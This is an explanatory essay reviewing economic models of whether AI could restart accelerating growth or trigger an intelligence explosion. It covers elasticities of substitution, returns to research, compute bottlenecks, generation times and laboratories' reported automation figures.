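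Birth rates could also recover. Jones notes that groups with unusually large families may become a larger share of the population, and that some economists expect fertility to rise as women's status improves. Slower population growth also need not reduce the number of researchers immediately. In his 2021 paper, Jones suggests that the world has missed many potential inventors in China and India, and many women everywhere. If they entered research, they could sustain growth for decades, but a society can make this gain only once.

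### Is steady growth only temporary?

Roodman objects to treating steady growth as normal because economists have no natural theory of it. Jones does offer a reason why population, at least, should grow exponentially. People, like bacteria, reproduce in proportion to their numbers, so constant birth and death rates produce a constant growth rate. No similar reason applies to education. For better schooling alone to sustain exponential growth, a child whose parents had twice as much human capital would have to learn twice as much in every hour of school.

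But birth rates have not been constant, and American income growth has not tracked population growth, which has long been falling in the United States and has risen and then fallen worldwide. Jones can answer that the United States uses ideas from all over the world, and that more education and research compensated for slower population growth. This is plausible, but it makes the steadiness of growth partly a coincidence. He attributes more than 80% of American growth since the 1950s to sources that must eventually run out, and nothing in the theory requires them to add up to 2% decade after decade.

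So although their models differ, neither Jones nor Roodman gives much reason to expect the last two centuries of steady growth to continue by default. Jones expects growth to slow unless something else increases research effort. Roodman can't rule out a lasting slowdown, but he also thinks steady growth could be a century-long interruption of the older acceleration.

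## How could AI take the place of population in the loop?

If the last century of steady growth is only an interruption, something has to take over the role that population used to play. Davidson argues that AI could do so:

1. Growth accelerated in the past because higher output led to more workers, who produced more ideas.
2. The acceleration stopped because people no longer have more children when they get richer.
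3. If AI could do any job that a person can do, people could use output to build more workers.
4. So if someone develops such AI, growth should start accelerating again.

The first premise is hard to verify because we can't tell from the ancient data whether growth accelerated smoothly, but the conclusion doesn't depend entirely on it. Davidson finds that many models designed to explain the last century's steady growth also predict growth above 30% a year if machines can replace workers well enough. How well they must replace workers depends on a quantity that economists have measured for decades.

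### The elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of machines. If firms respond by using 0.5% more machines per worker, the elasticity is 0.5. A standard formula for output with two equally important inputs is

Y = (½·K^ρ + ½·L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (ε − 1)/ε

K is capital, L is labour and ε is the elasticity. When ε is 1, the formula becomes Y = K^½·L^½. The table shows output when labour stays at 1 and capital increases.

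| Capital | Output if ε = 0.5 | Output if ε = 1 | Output if ε = 2 | Output with perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 32 | 266 | 500 |

When the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is below 1, the scarce input limits output, so even a thousand times as much capital only doubles it. When the elasticity is above 1, capital can eventually drive growth by itself. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025), a review of the theory, Trammell and Korinek conclude that the elasticity is currently no higher than 1. For them, the central question is whether and when AI will raise it above 1.

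### Automating part of production

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat AI as the latest stage of a process of automation that began with the spinning jenny and the steam engine. In their model, production requires many tasks, which are poor substitutes for one another. Machines do the automated tasks and people do the rest.

If the elasticity between tasks is 0.5, their equations imply a ceiling on output, however many machines there are:

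maximum output = L / (share of tasks left to people)²

Automating half of all tasks lets an economy produce at most 4 times what people could produce without machines. Automating 90% raises the limit to 100 times, and automating 99% raises it to 10,000 times. So partial automation can make people much richer, but once the share of tasks automated stops rising, growth falls back to whatever rate other improvements in technology can sustain.

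Continuous automation can sustain growth without accelerating it. If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 2% a year. In a simulation with this growth rate, Aghion and colleagues find that workers still earn about two-thirds of all income even as their share of the tasks approaches zero, because their tasks are the scarce ones. This may be one reason two centuries of automation have not made growth in rich countries accelerate indefinitely.

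Fast automation could still produce explosive growth for a while. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) includes this among its three main arguments for such growth. In the example above, going from 50% to 99% automation raises the ceiling on output 2,500-fold. If this took twenty years, and people could build machines quickly enough to keep up, output would grow by an average of 48% a year. Growth would then slow unless machines took over the last 1% of tasks.

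### Automating all of production

Now suppose that machines can do every task in production, including building more machines. Output is then Y = A·K, where A is the annual output of one unit of capital. If society reinvests a share s of output, and a share δ of capital wears out each year, then

growth rate = s·A − δ

For example, suppose each unit of capital produces its own value in a year (A = 1), society reinvests 20% of output, and 5% of capital wears out each year. The economy then grows by 15% a year. This is very fast, but the rate is constant, because twice as many machines build twice as many new ones.

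Growth accelerates if technology also improves. If A rises by 2% a year, growth in the example starts at 17% and reaches 37% after 35 years and 77% after 70. Aghion and colleagues call this a Type I explosion, in which growth rises without limit but output is finite at every date. They call a finite-time singularity a Type II explosion.

Natural resources could prevent even a Type I explosion, since machines can't make more land. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which natural resources always earn 5% of income, slightly more than they do now. If machines did all the work, output would grow in the long run at a constant 20 times the growth rate of technology, or 20% a year if technology improved by 1% a year. Today the multiple is about 1.5, before counting population growth.

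Trammell and Korinek point out that if people can build a machine that does all human work at some fixed cost, however high, rising wages will eventually make it worth building. Full automation could therefore come without a sudden advance in AI. But we can't tell from this argument whether it would take ten years or three hundred.

### Automating research

In the examples so far, technology improved at a fixed pace. If AI also does the research, the pace depends on the number of AI workers, which rises in proportion to output. Trammell and Korinek note that this gives the same structure as Kremer's model of the Malthusian past, with machines in place of people. The scale effect is therefore again

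B = λ − β(1−α)

where λ describes how much extra researchers speed up progress and β how much harder ideas get to find. Here α is the percentage by which output rises when AI workers and other machines increase by 1%.

The table uses a λ of 1 and a β of 3, as estimated for the American economy. It assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between people and machines in production, so α is also the share of production that machines do.

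| What machines can do | α | B | Growth without more human workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All research, no production | 0 | −2 | Slows down |
| All research, a third of production | 1/3 | −1 | Slows down |
| All research, two-thirds of production | 2/3 | 0 | Steady |
| All research, all production, with land earning 5% of income | 0.95 | 0.85 | Accelerates to a singularity |

Erdil and Besiroglu find that growth accelerates once α exceeds about 0.68, which is nearly the same threshold. If the elasticity is below 1, the threshold is much higher. The number of people then limits output until machines can do everything, so even an economy that had automated 90% of its production would eventually behave as in the first row.

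Automating production therefore matters more for long-run growth than automating research, although discussions of self-improving AI usually concentrate on research. If people still do the production, growth accelerates only when the return to research (r = λ/β) is above 1. For the economy as a whole, r is about a third. If the human workforce grew by 1% a year, fully automating research would raise the long-run growth rate of technology from 0.33% to just 0.5%.

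Aghion and colleagues get a singularity from automated research alone, but only by assuming that β is below 1. They also show that one is possible when machines do just half of production and half of research. Their example uses a β of 0.5, and with a β of 3 its growth would slow down. (Charles Jones has since marked an error in the published proof of the general result, but Trammell supplied a correct one.) Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that ideas may be getting harder to find for reasons that AI can't change.

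However, r could be higher for AI researchers than for people. Research may have drawn in less able people as it expanded, whereas a laboratory could run any number of copies of its best AI system. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu that r would be about three-fifths without this decline in ability, which is nearly double the usual estimate but still below 1. A laboratory could also use its computing power to run larger AI systems instead of more of them, which might avoid some of the duplication that occurs when many people work separately. And r varies widely between fields. It is about 5 for computer chips and may be above 1 for software.

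Even with a low r, automating research could give a large, temporary boost to growth. Information-processing equipment accounts for less than 2% of American GDP, so spending on AI researchers could rise many times over before the size of the economy limited it. In that time, the AI researchers might work out how to automate production, which Trammell and Korinek think could make the acceleration last.

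More AI researchers might not help much if each experiment has to wait for the result of the last, because beyond a certain point extra researchers would stop speeding up progress. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) models the effect of AI in any field as depending on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how severe the bottlenecks are.

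Incentives may be another obstacle. Aghion and colleagues describe a model in which every invention needs one step that AI can do and another that only people can. As AI speeds up its step, each invention becomes obsolete sooner and earns less, so firms have less reason to pay people to do the human step. In the extreme case, innovation stops. This result requires people to remain essential to research, so it applies only to partial automation.

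### How chips become workers

AI systems run on chips, so the size of an AI workforce depends on computing:

number of AI workers = effective compute / computing each worker needs

Effective compute is the amount of hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. To take round numbers, assume the available chips perform 10²² operations per second and an AI worker needs 10¹⁵.

| Assumption | Number of AI workers |
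|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 million |
| Algorithms become twice as efficient | 20 million |
| The number of chips doubles too | 40 million |
| Starting point, but each worker needs 100 times as much computing | 100,000 |

The figure of 10¹⁵ is a best guess for the human brain by Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy. Trammell and Korinek use it to calculate that the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. The calculation assumes software as capable and efficient as the brain, so it estimates what the hardware might support, not what current AI systems can do.

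The total computing power of Nvidia's chips has doubled about every ten months for the last six years. A workforce that grew as fast would more than double every year, while world population has never grown by much more than 2% a year. If AI workers could replace people, the loop would run far faster than it ever did with population, as long as chip production could keep up.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the hardware for one such worker, enough to match the brain, would cost about $15,000 at the chip prices they use. If technology and chip prices stay the same and each AI worker is as productive as an average American, they calculate that a society would have to reinvest about 20% of its output to grow by more than 30% a year. That is in line with past saving rates in Western countries. Delays of a few years between investment and production would reduce growth only slightly.

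By their formula, the required share of output rises from about a third if each worker costs $30,000 to all of it at $150,000. The $15,000 also covers only computing, whereas much of the world's work needs a body too. The calculation shows that growth of 30% a year doesn't require implausible amounts of saving, provided AI can do the full range of human work.

### Three loops

Effective compute can grow because algorithms improve, because each dollar buys more computing or because people spend more dollars on it. Each of these can feed back on itself:

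- **Software loop:** better algorithms → more or better AI researchers on the same chips → better algorithms
- **Hardware loop:** better chip design and manufacture → more computing per dollar → more AI researchers → better chip design and manufacture
- **Output loop:** more output → more investment in chips, factories and research → more AI workers and better technology → more output

The output loop is the closest to the historical one, with AI workers in place of children. The software loop has no historical equivalent, since it could run without new chips or an increase in world output. AI research could therefore accelerate while economic growth doesn't.

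Aghion and colleagues make this distinction with a model in which an AI system improves its own intelligence. If each improvement makes the next one sufficiently easier, intelligence becomes infinite in finite time. Output doesn't necessarily do the same, because producing most things also requires physical work, and greater intelligence doesn't directly make a machine lift or dig faster. Output would explode only if the AI could also invent much better ways of doing the physical work, and natural laws may limit how much those methods can improve.

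### How likely did the argument's proponents think it was?

In his 2021 report, Davidson put the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at more than 10%. He estimated a more than 30% chance that someone would develop sufficiently advanced AI in time and, if so, a more than one-third chance that explosive growth would follow. His main reasons for doubt were tasks that resist automation and other limits on how fast an economy can grow.

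Erdil and Besiroglu examined the arguments in more quantitative detail. They considered nine objections, including regulation and shortages of land, energy and capital, and found none decisive. They put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. Because this estimate covers both steps, it implies at least about a 50% chance of explosive growth if widespread automation occurs. But they warned against high confidence, partly because they were applying growth models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

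Most economists probably gave much lower odds. Davidson cites a survey in which every expert was at least 90% sure that average growth in income per person would stay below 5% a year until 2100. But the survey didn't mention AI or include questions specifically about extreme outcomes, so it is unclear how many of the experts had considered the argument and rejected it.

Later work focuses on how the loops would operate, and Trammell and Korinek describe two models published in 2025. In one, by Davidson, Korinek and two others, better hardware and better software both increase the number of AI researchers. The other, GATE, by Erdil, Besiroglu and others, suggests that AI could do nearly all research within several years, followed by rapid economic growth. Trammell and Korinek caution that parts of it are speculative, and they give no probabilities of their own.

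Davidson made his estimate more than a year before ChatGPT's release. AI progress since then is a good reason to raise his 30% probability that sufficiently advanced AI will arrive. It is much weaker evidence about whether explosive growth would follow, because that also depends on how the rest of the economy responds.

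## Could better algorithms alone keep AI progress accelerating?

The software loop could run much faster than the other two, because a laboratory can use an improved AI system for research almost immediately, whereas new chips and data centres take years to build. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, concentrate on software for this reason. They define an intelligence explosion as an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Their group includes researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies trying to automate AI research.

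### The condition for acceleration

Suppose AI does all AI research and the number of chips never changes. Let A be the efficiency of the algorithms, so that doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run. In Kremer's general equation, technology grows at a rate of g·P^λ·A^(−β), where P is the number of people. If AI researchers replace the people, and their number rises in proportion to A, the equation becomes

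growth rate of A = g·A^(λ−β)

The scale effect (B) is therefore λ − β. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if the return to research (r = λ/β) is above 1. In that case, doubling all the research done so far more than doubles efficiency, so the AI workforce grows faster than the effort needed for the next improvement.

For example, let λ be 0.6, so that twice as many researchers make progress about 50% faster. If r is 1.2, then β is 0.5 and each doubling of efficiency takes about 7% less time than the last. If r is 0.7, then β is about 0.86 and each doubling takes about 20% longer than the last. The table shows the total time needed if the first doubling takes six months.

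| Doublings of efficiency | Total improvement | Time if r = 1.2 | Time if r = 1 | Time if r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2-fold | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 5 | 32-fold | 2.2 years | 2.5 years | 3.7 years |
| 10 | 1,000-fold | 3.7 years | 5 years | 13 years |
| 20 | 1 million-fold | 5.6 years | 10 years | 88 years |
| No limit | Infinite | 7.5 years | Never | Never |

When r is only slightly above 1, algorithms must improve enormously before growth accelerates much. At r = 1.2, the growth rate rises tenfold only after 33 doublings of algorithmic efficiency, a ten-billion-fold improvement. At r = 1.9, it takes about 12 doublings, or a 3,300-fold improvement. Algorithms may reach a limit long before either point.

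Progress could also speed up a great deal when r is below 1, but only for a while. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading company's chips could support the equivalent of millions of top researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands. Suppose efficiency had been doubling every eight months, and the switch to AI researchers made progress ten times as fast. Even with an r of 0.7, efficiency would double about 13 times in a little over three years before progress slowed to its old pace. At the old pace, it would have doubled only five times in that period.

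### Estimates of the return to research

No laboratory has fully automated its research, so economists estimate r from a period when people did nearly all of it. If algorithms improved at a steady rate while research effort grew, the extra effort must have just offset the rising difficulty of finding ideas. It follows from the idea production function that

r = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

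Both growth rates are logarithmic, so the formula compares numbers of doublings. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses annual growth of about 2.5-fold in efficiency and about 2.4-fold in laboratory staff, which gives an r of 1.07.

Tadepalli also collects earlier estimates. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) used computer chess in *Estimating Idea Production*. The research organisation Forethought published two reports in 2025. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared efficiency gains with the growth of research inputs in several fields, while Davidson and Thomas Houlden relied on computer vision. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) made separate estimates for vision and language models in an article for the research organisation Epoch AI.

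| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several | | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

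Most of the central values are above 1, and two of the ranges don't go below it. But the other four include values both above and below 1, so the estimates together don't establish whether progress would accelerate. All of the central values are well above the economy-wide value of about a third, so software seems to be an unusually productive field for research.

Chan and colleagues take Ho and Whitfill's results as evidence that diminishing returns would not prevent an intelligence explosion. They calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else slowed progress, AI would progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. They acknowledge that this rests on limited data and a simplified model.

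The estimates also depend on what counts as research effort. Laboratories have expanded their computing for experiments even faster than their staff. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if this computing counts as an input, research effort has grown about 3.2-fold a year. Tadepalli's estimate of r would then fall from 1.07 to 0.80.

### How fast are algorithms improving?

The other half of the calculation is even less certain, because estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) examined 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated how much the computing needed to train a model to a given level of performance fell each year. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) made a similar estimate for image classifiers.

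*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tracked the cost of running models, rather than training them, to reach a given score on a test of graduate-level science questions. It used models that anyone can download and excluded price declines due to cheaper hardware. This is the most relevant measure for the software loop, because the number of AIs that can do research depends on how much computing each one needs to run. But the estimate is based on a small number of models over a short period.

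In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues retrained old designs with and without particular innovations. They could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Innovations whose benefit depended on the scale of training contributed a factor of 2,700, and the rest contributed a factor of only about 2.6.

Two other estimates cover every stage of model development, including training after the initial training on text. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) put progress at about 3.5-fold a year, and Ho (2026) at tenfold. The table shows the r that each rate would imply if research effort grew 2.4-fold a year.

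| What the estimate covers | Improvement per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Training gains that don't depend on scale | 1.09-fold | 0.1 |
| Training image classifiers | 2.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Training language models | 2.7-fold | 1.2 |
| Running language models | 3.2-fold | 1.4 |
| All stages (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker) | 3.5-fold | 1.5 |
| All stages (Ho) | 10-fold | 2.7 |

Four of the six rates are between 2.5- and 3.5-fold a year. The lowest rate is the most troubling for the software loop, because the loop has to work with a fixed number of chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give an extreme example in which a better algorithm helps only if the training run is large enough. Once algorithms are as good as the largest run on the existing chips can use, further improvements don't help until there are more chips.

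But researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected their computing power to keep growing. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a laboratory with fixed computing power would have more reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as universities already do to some extent. So such a laboratory might achieve more than the historical record suggests, though there is little direct evidence of how much more.

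### Experiments need chips

AI systems that do research need computing both to think and to test their ideas. According to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. If the number of AI researchers grew a thousandfold while the number of chips stayed the same, each researcher would have a thousandth as much computing for experiments.

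Whether this would stop the loop depends on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and experimental computing. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) estimated it in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using changes in the relative cost of the two inputs. Their estimate was 2.58 when they counted all research computing, which would mean that extra researchers can readily make up for a shortage of chips. It fell to −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when they measured computing by the number of experiments as large as a leading training run. An elasticity of zero would mean that laboratories need researchers and experiments in fixed proportions.

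These two results have opposite implications. A laboratory with a fixed number of chips can run only a fixed number of experiments of a given size. If the second result is right, extra AI researchers would eventually add nothing, and progress would slow as ideas got harder to find, even if r were well above 1.

Chan and colleagues reply that experiments may not need to grow with the largest training runs. Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and further research might improve these predictions. But an innovation that helps only at large scale is hard to discover in a small experiment, and Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues attribute most of the past gains to such innovations. Cunningham and colleagues propose that a laboratory test this directly by giving teams different amounts of computing and staff, though they note that this would be expensive.

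Training data could be another constraint. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028. A shortage of data may matter less for AI research than for other fields, because an AI system can generate its own attempts at a programming or optimisation problem and check which ones work. In biology, it would often have to wait for a laboratory experiment.

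### Some research has to happen in sequence

The simple equation assumes that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same factor. With a λ of 0.6, a million times as many researchers would make progress 4,000 times as fast. No field has ever expanded by anything like that much, so this extrapolates far beyond the evidence. Philip Trammell examines the alternative to a constant factor in *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* (2026), a paper on how far people or machines can divide research into parts that proceed at the same time.

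If research has a maximum speed because experiments have to wait for one another, then for any β above zero, progress would eventually slow as A rose. An r above 1 wouldn't prevent this slowdown, because r is constant in the simple equation, but λ would fall towards zero as the workforce grew.

Better algorithms could make each AI researcher faster or more capable, which would shorten some of the steps that have to happen in sequence, but not all of them. Chan and colleagues note that the largest training runs can take three months or more. Laboratories can instead train an existing model further, and more efficient methods can reach a given level of performance sooner. It is unclear how much of AI progress could come from such shortcuts.

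### Efficiency and capability

In the simple model, enough copies of a weak AI system can replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that by the same logic, enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks that are poor substitutes for one another, some of which AI can't yet do.

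Better algorithms can increase AI's contribution to research in two ways. Greater efficiency lets the same chips do more work on the tasks AI can already do, but if only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck on the remaining tasks. Greater capability lets AI do more of the tasks, but without efficiency gains, a laboratory has to spread the same amount of AI labour over them. Progress keeps accelerating only if the return to research is above 1 for both efficiency and capability, so the outcome depends on the lower return.

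The return for efficiency is the r of 1.07 in the table of estimates. To measure capability, Tadepalli uses the time horizon, which METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, defines as the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. The length of a task is how long it takes a skilled person. His calculation has four steps:

1. Since 2023, the time horizon has doubled about every 131 days.
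2. About 46% of this growth came from software and the rest from more computing for training.
3. If research tasks vary in length as METR's test tasks do, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before.
4. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 between tasks, the return for capability is 3.45.

Tadepalli then varied all the inputs within plausible ranges. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of his simulations. In 37%, only the capability return was above 1, in 7% only the efficiency return was, and in 7% neither was. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress mattered more than uncertainty about all the other inputs combined. AI progress kept accelerating in 85% of the simulations in the fifth with the fastest efficiency progress, but in none of those in the slowest fifth.

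As Tadepalli says, 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The figure depends on the ranges he chose, and his model leaves out the need for computing power to run experiments, which could prevent an acceleration even if both returns were high. The model also leaves out full automation, since it assumes people always keep some share of the tasks, and counts better-than-human research judgement only as higher efficiency.

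The result for capability is less certain than the one for efficiency, although its central value is much higher. Only 15 of the 96 test tasks he used took people more than four hours, and none took more than 18.5, so the calculation provides little evidence about projects that take months. When he fitted the same curve to the tasks longer than one hour, each doubling of the horizon automated only about 30% of the remaining work. This would cut the return for capability from 3.45 to about 1.4. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, which much real research lacks.

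### How strong is the loop now?

The condition that r is above 1 applies only once AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues derive a more general version that economists can also use while people still do part of it. They multiply the elasticities around the loop:

loop strength = r × (effect of algorithms on capability) × (effect of capability on research effort)

If the product is above 1, AI progress accelerates without any growth in staff or chips. In the simple model with full automation, doubling efficiency doubles research effort, so the last two terms multiply to 1 and the product equals r. When AI does only part of the work, those two terms usually multiply to less than 1, so r has to be higher for progress to accelerate.

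Cunningham and colleagues quantify the loop by measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. They assume an r of 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year. On past trends, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. For the loop to sustain itself, that 4.5-point gain would have to double research effort, or raise it by roughly 15% per point.

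Doubling algorithmic efficiency seems to raise research effort by less than a self-sustaining acceleration requires. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model from 2026, scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since estimated that AI makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. At that rate, doubling algorithmic efficiency raises research effort by a little under 50%, about half of the required increase.

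Cunningham and colleagues think the true figure is even lower. The fourfold gain is the engineers' own estimate and probably too high, and their labour is only one input to research. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold. A twofold gain would mean only about 4% per point.

However, the 15% threshold depends heavily on r. With Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.89 for language models, it would fall to about 8%, and a loop that added 9% per point would already be strong enough. So unless r is near 1 or the engineers overestimated their gains, the calculation is not good evidence that the loop is still too weak. They probably did overestimate them, but that alone doesn't justify a confident conclusion.

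The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI became much more useful for research. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of each extra point to keep rising, and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. Chan and colleagues go slightly further, saying the gains from newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

### Acceleration in narrow skills

The loop needs only the skills that improve algorithms, which Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capabilities. Broad capabilities raise output in the wider economy. AI systems could improve ever faster at optimising code but slowly at most other jobs. This could happen if optimisation mainly requires clever algorithms, whereas other jobs also require data that is hard to collect. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would probably extend to other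 work that a computer can check quickly, such as much of mathematics and programming.

The acceleration might also run out if AI can improve only part of the training process. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total by 45%. Making it infinitely efficient would cut the total by only 50%, so little further gain is possible. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, which ends unless AI also learns to improve the other process.

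A METR experiment shows something similar on a small scale. Cunningham, Shetty and colleagues had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model, a problem many people compete on. The agents found some improvements more cheaply than people could, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements, for about $2,500 per 1% increase in speed. This suggests that the agents had used up the easy ideas, although the experiment covers only one task and the main result for the agents comes from a single run.

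### What the laboratories report

The companies' own figures show that AI does a rapidly growing part of their research. Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. But engineers also design experiments and decide what to build, so the amount of code is a poor measure of research effort. Code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and mid-2026, twice the productivity gain Anthropic's engineers reported.

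Anthropic's automation index is more informative. It divides the company's model development work into 378 categories, weights each by the staff time spent on it, and rates how far AI has automated it. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

This is fast, but in Tadepalli's model people would still be a severe bottleneck. With his elasticity of 0.61, automating 26% of research tasks could raise total research effort at most 2.2-fold, however cheap AI labour became. Automating 90% would raise the limit to about 370-fold.

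The index also gives a rough check on his estimate for capability. The share of work left to people fell from 99% to 74% in five months, less than a third of the annual rate his calculation implies. If 46% of this fall came from software, the return for capability would be just under 1 instead of 3.45. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic measures the work that staff hand over, while Tadepalli is trying to measure what AI could do. Five months is also a very short period. Still, the lower figure is another reason to doubt that capability will easily keep up.

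OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The company is unlikely to have made this change unless it found AI useful for research. But it didn't publish the share itself, which could have risen from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%. To estimate the strength of the loop, Cunningham and colleagues need to know what share of a laboratory's research costs goes to this kind of computing, but they could not find that figure for any laboratory.

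Anthropic has also compared AI and human decisions about what to do next in AI research. Its Claude Mythos Preview model made better choices than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for its 2025 models. But AI systems still fail at some tasks that experienced researchers can do. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 could not solve some of OpenAI's research debugging problems, which take people hours or days.

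### Acceleration without infinity

In Tadepalli's model, as in the simple equation, any lasting acceleration leads to a finite-time singularity. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that this happens largely because each improvement in these equations feeds back instantly. In reality, a laboratory has to develop and train a better system before that system can contribute to the next one. Ord calls this delay the generation time.

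In an economy-style equation with a B of 1, suppose capability starts at 1 and initially grows at 100% a year. If improvements feed back instantly, capability becomes infinite after one year. If they feed back only once a year, capability rises to 2 after one year, then to 6, 42 and 1,806 in the following years. The growth rate still rises every year, but capability always remains finite.

Ord proves that models with separate generations can reach a singularity only if the generation time shrinks fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period. He takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who imagined AI researchers that repeatedly double the speed of computers and work twice as fast after each doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, and the speed becomes infinite after four years. If there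 is a minimum generation time, no rate of improvement per generation can produce a singularity.

Ord thinks the generation time very likely has a minimum. A laboratory can improve the software tools around a model in seconds or minutes, but these tools are a tiny part of what makes AI better at research, and improving them would soon stop helping. Training a new model takes far longer. He considers it plausible that progress would accelerate while AI shortened the generation time, then settle at a fast but constant exponential rate once the generation time reached its minimum. Progress would eventually level off as AI approached some limit, such as the best performance possible with the available hardware or data.

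This is compatible with the condition Cunningham and colleagues derive. They ask whether the growth rate of AI progress would rise, whereas Ord asks what would happen if it kept rising. They also define a self-sustaining acceleration separately from an explosion to infinity. In practice, how long the acceleration lasts may matter more than whether the equation has a singularity. For example, if the time between AI generations fell from six months to a minimum of one month, and each generation brought the same proportional improvement, AI progress would become six times as fast and then stop accelerating.

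Ord also warns that a quantity can become infinite without AI becoming infinitely intelligent. An infinite METR time horizon, for example, would mean only that an AI system never fails at the kinds of tasks in METR's tests. It could still be poor at learning from a few examples, or at work whose answers are hard to check.

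## What do chips and reinvested output add?

A software loop that fades out on a fixed number of chips might sustain itself if AI also made chips cheaper and raised the output that pays for them. Davidson, Halperin and two colleagues (2026) model these loops together in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper, they report that growth could become superexponential if AI did only 13% of the tasks in every sector. Co-author Anton Korinek now works at the Anthropic Institute but did this research at the University of Virginia.

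### A network of research sectors

The model divides the economy into production and several fields of research, and progress in one field helps the others. Better algorithms and cheaper chips both provide more AI workers for software and chip research. Davidson and colleagues call this the technological feedback loop. In the economic feedback loop, AI raises output, and society spends part of the increase on more chips and research.

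Both loops work through the size of the AI workforce:

AI workers = efficiency of algorithms × computing per dollar × dollars' worth of chips

A 1% improvement in any of the three gives 1% more AI workers. The model assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between research tasks, so if AI does a share f of the tasks in a field, 1% more AI workers raise that field's total research effort by f%. The field's technology then improves by r·f%, where r is the return to research.

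With just two fields, software (S) and hardware (H), and constant spending on chips, growth is superexponential if

r_S·f_S + r_H·f_H > 1

For example, suppose the return is 1.2 in software and 5 in hardware, and AI does half of software research and a tenth of hardware research. If the AI workforce grows by 1%, algorithms improve by 0.6% and computing per dollar by 0.5%. Together these add another 1.1% to the AI workforce, which is more than the original 1%, so each round of growth is larger than the last. Neither field could produce this acceleration alone. With only the software loop, the original 1% would lead to a further 0.6%, then 0.36%, with each gain smaller than the last, and the total would level off at 2.5%.

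If spending on chips rises with output, there are two more terms, for production (P) and for all other research (G):

loop strength = r_S·f_S + r_H·f_H + f_P + r_G·f_G / (labour's share of income)

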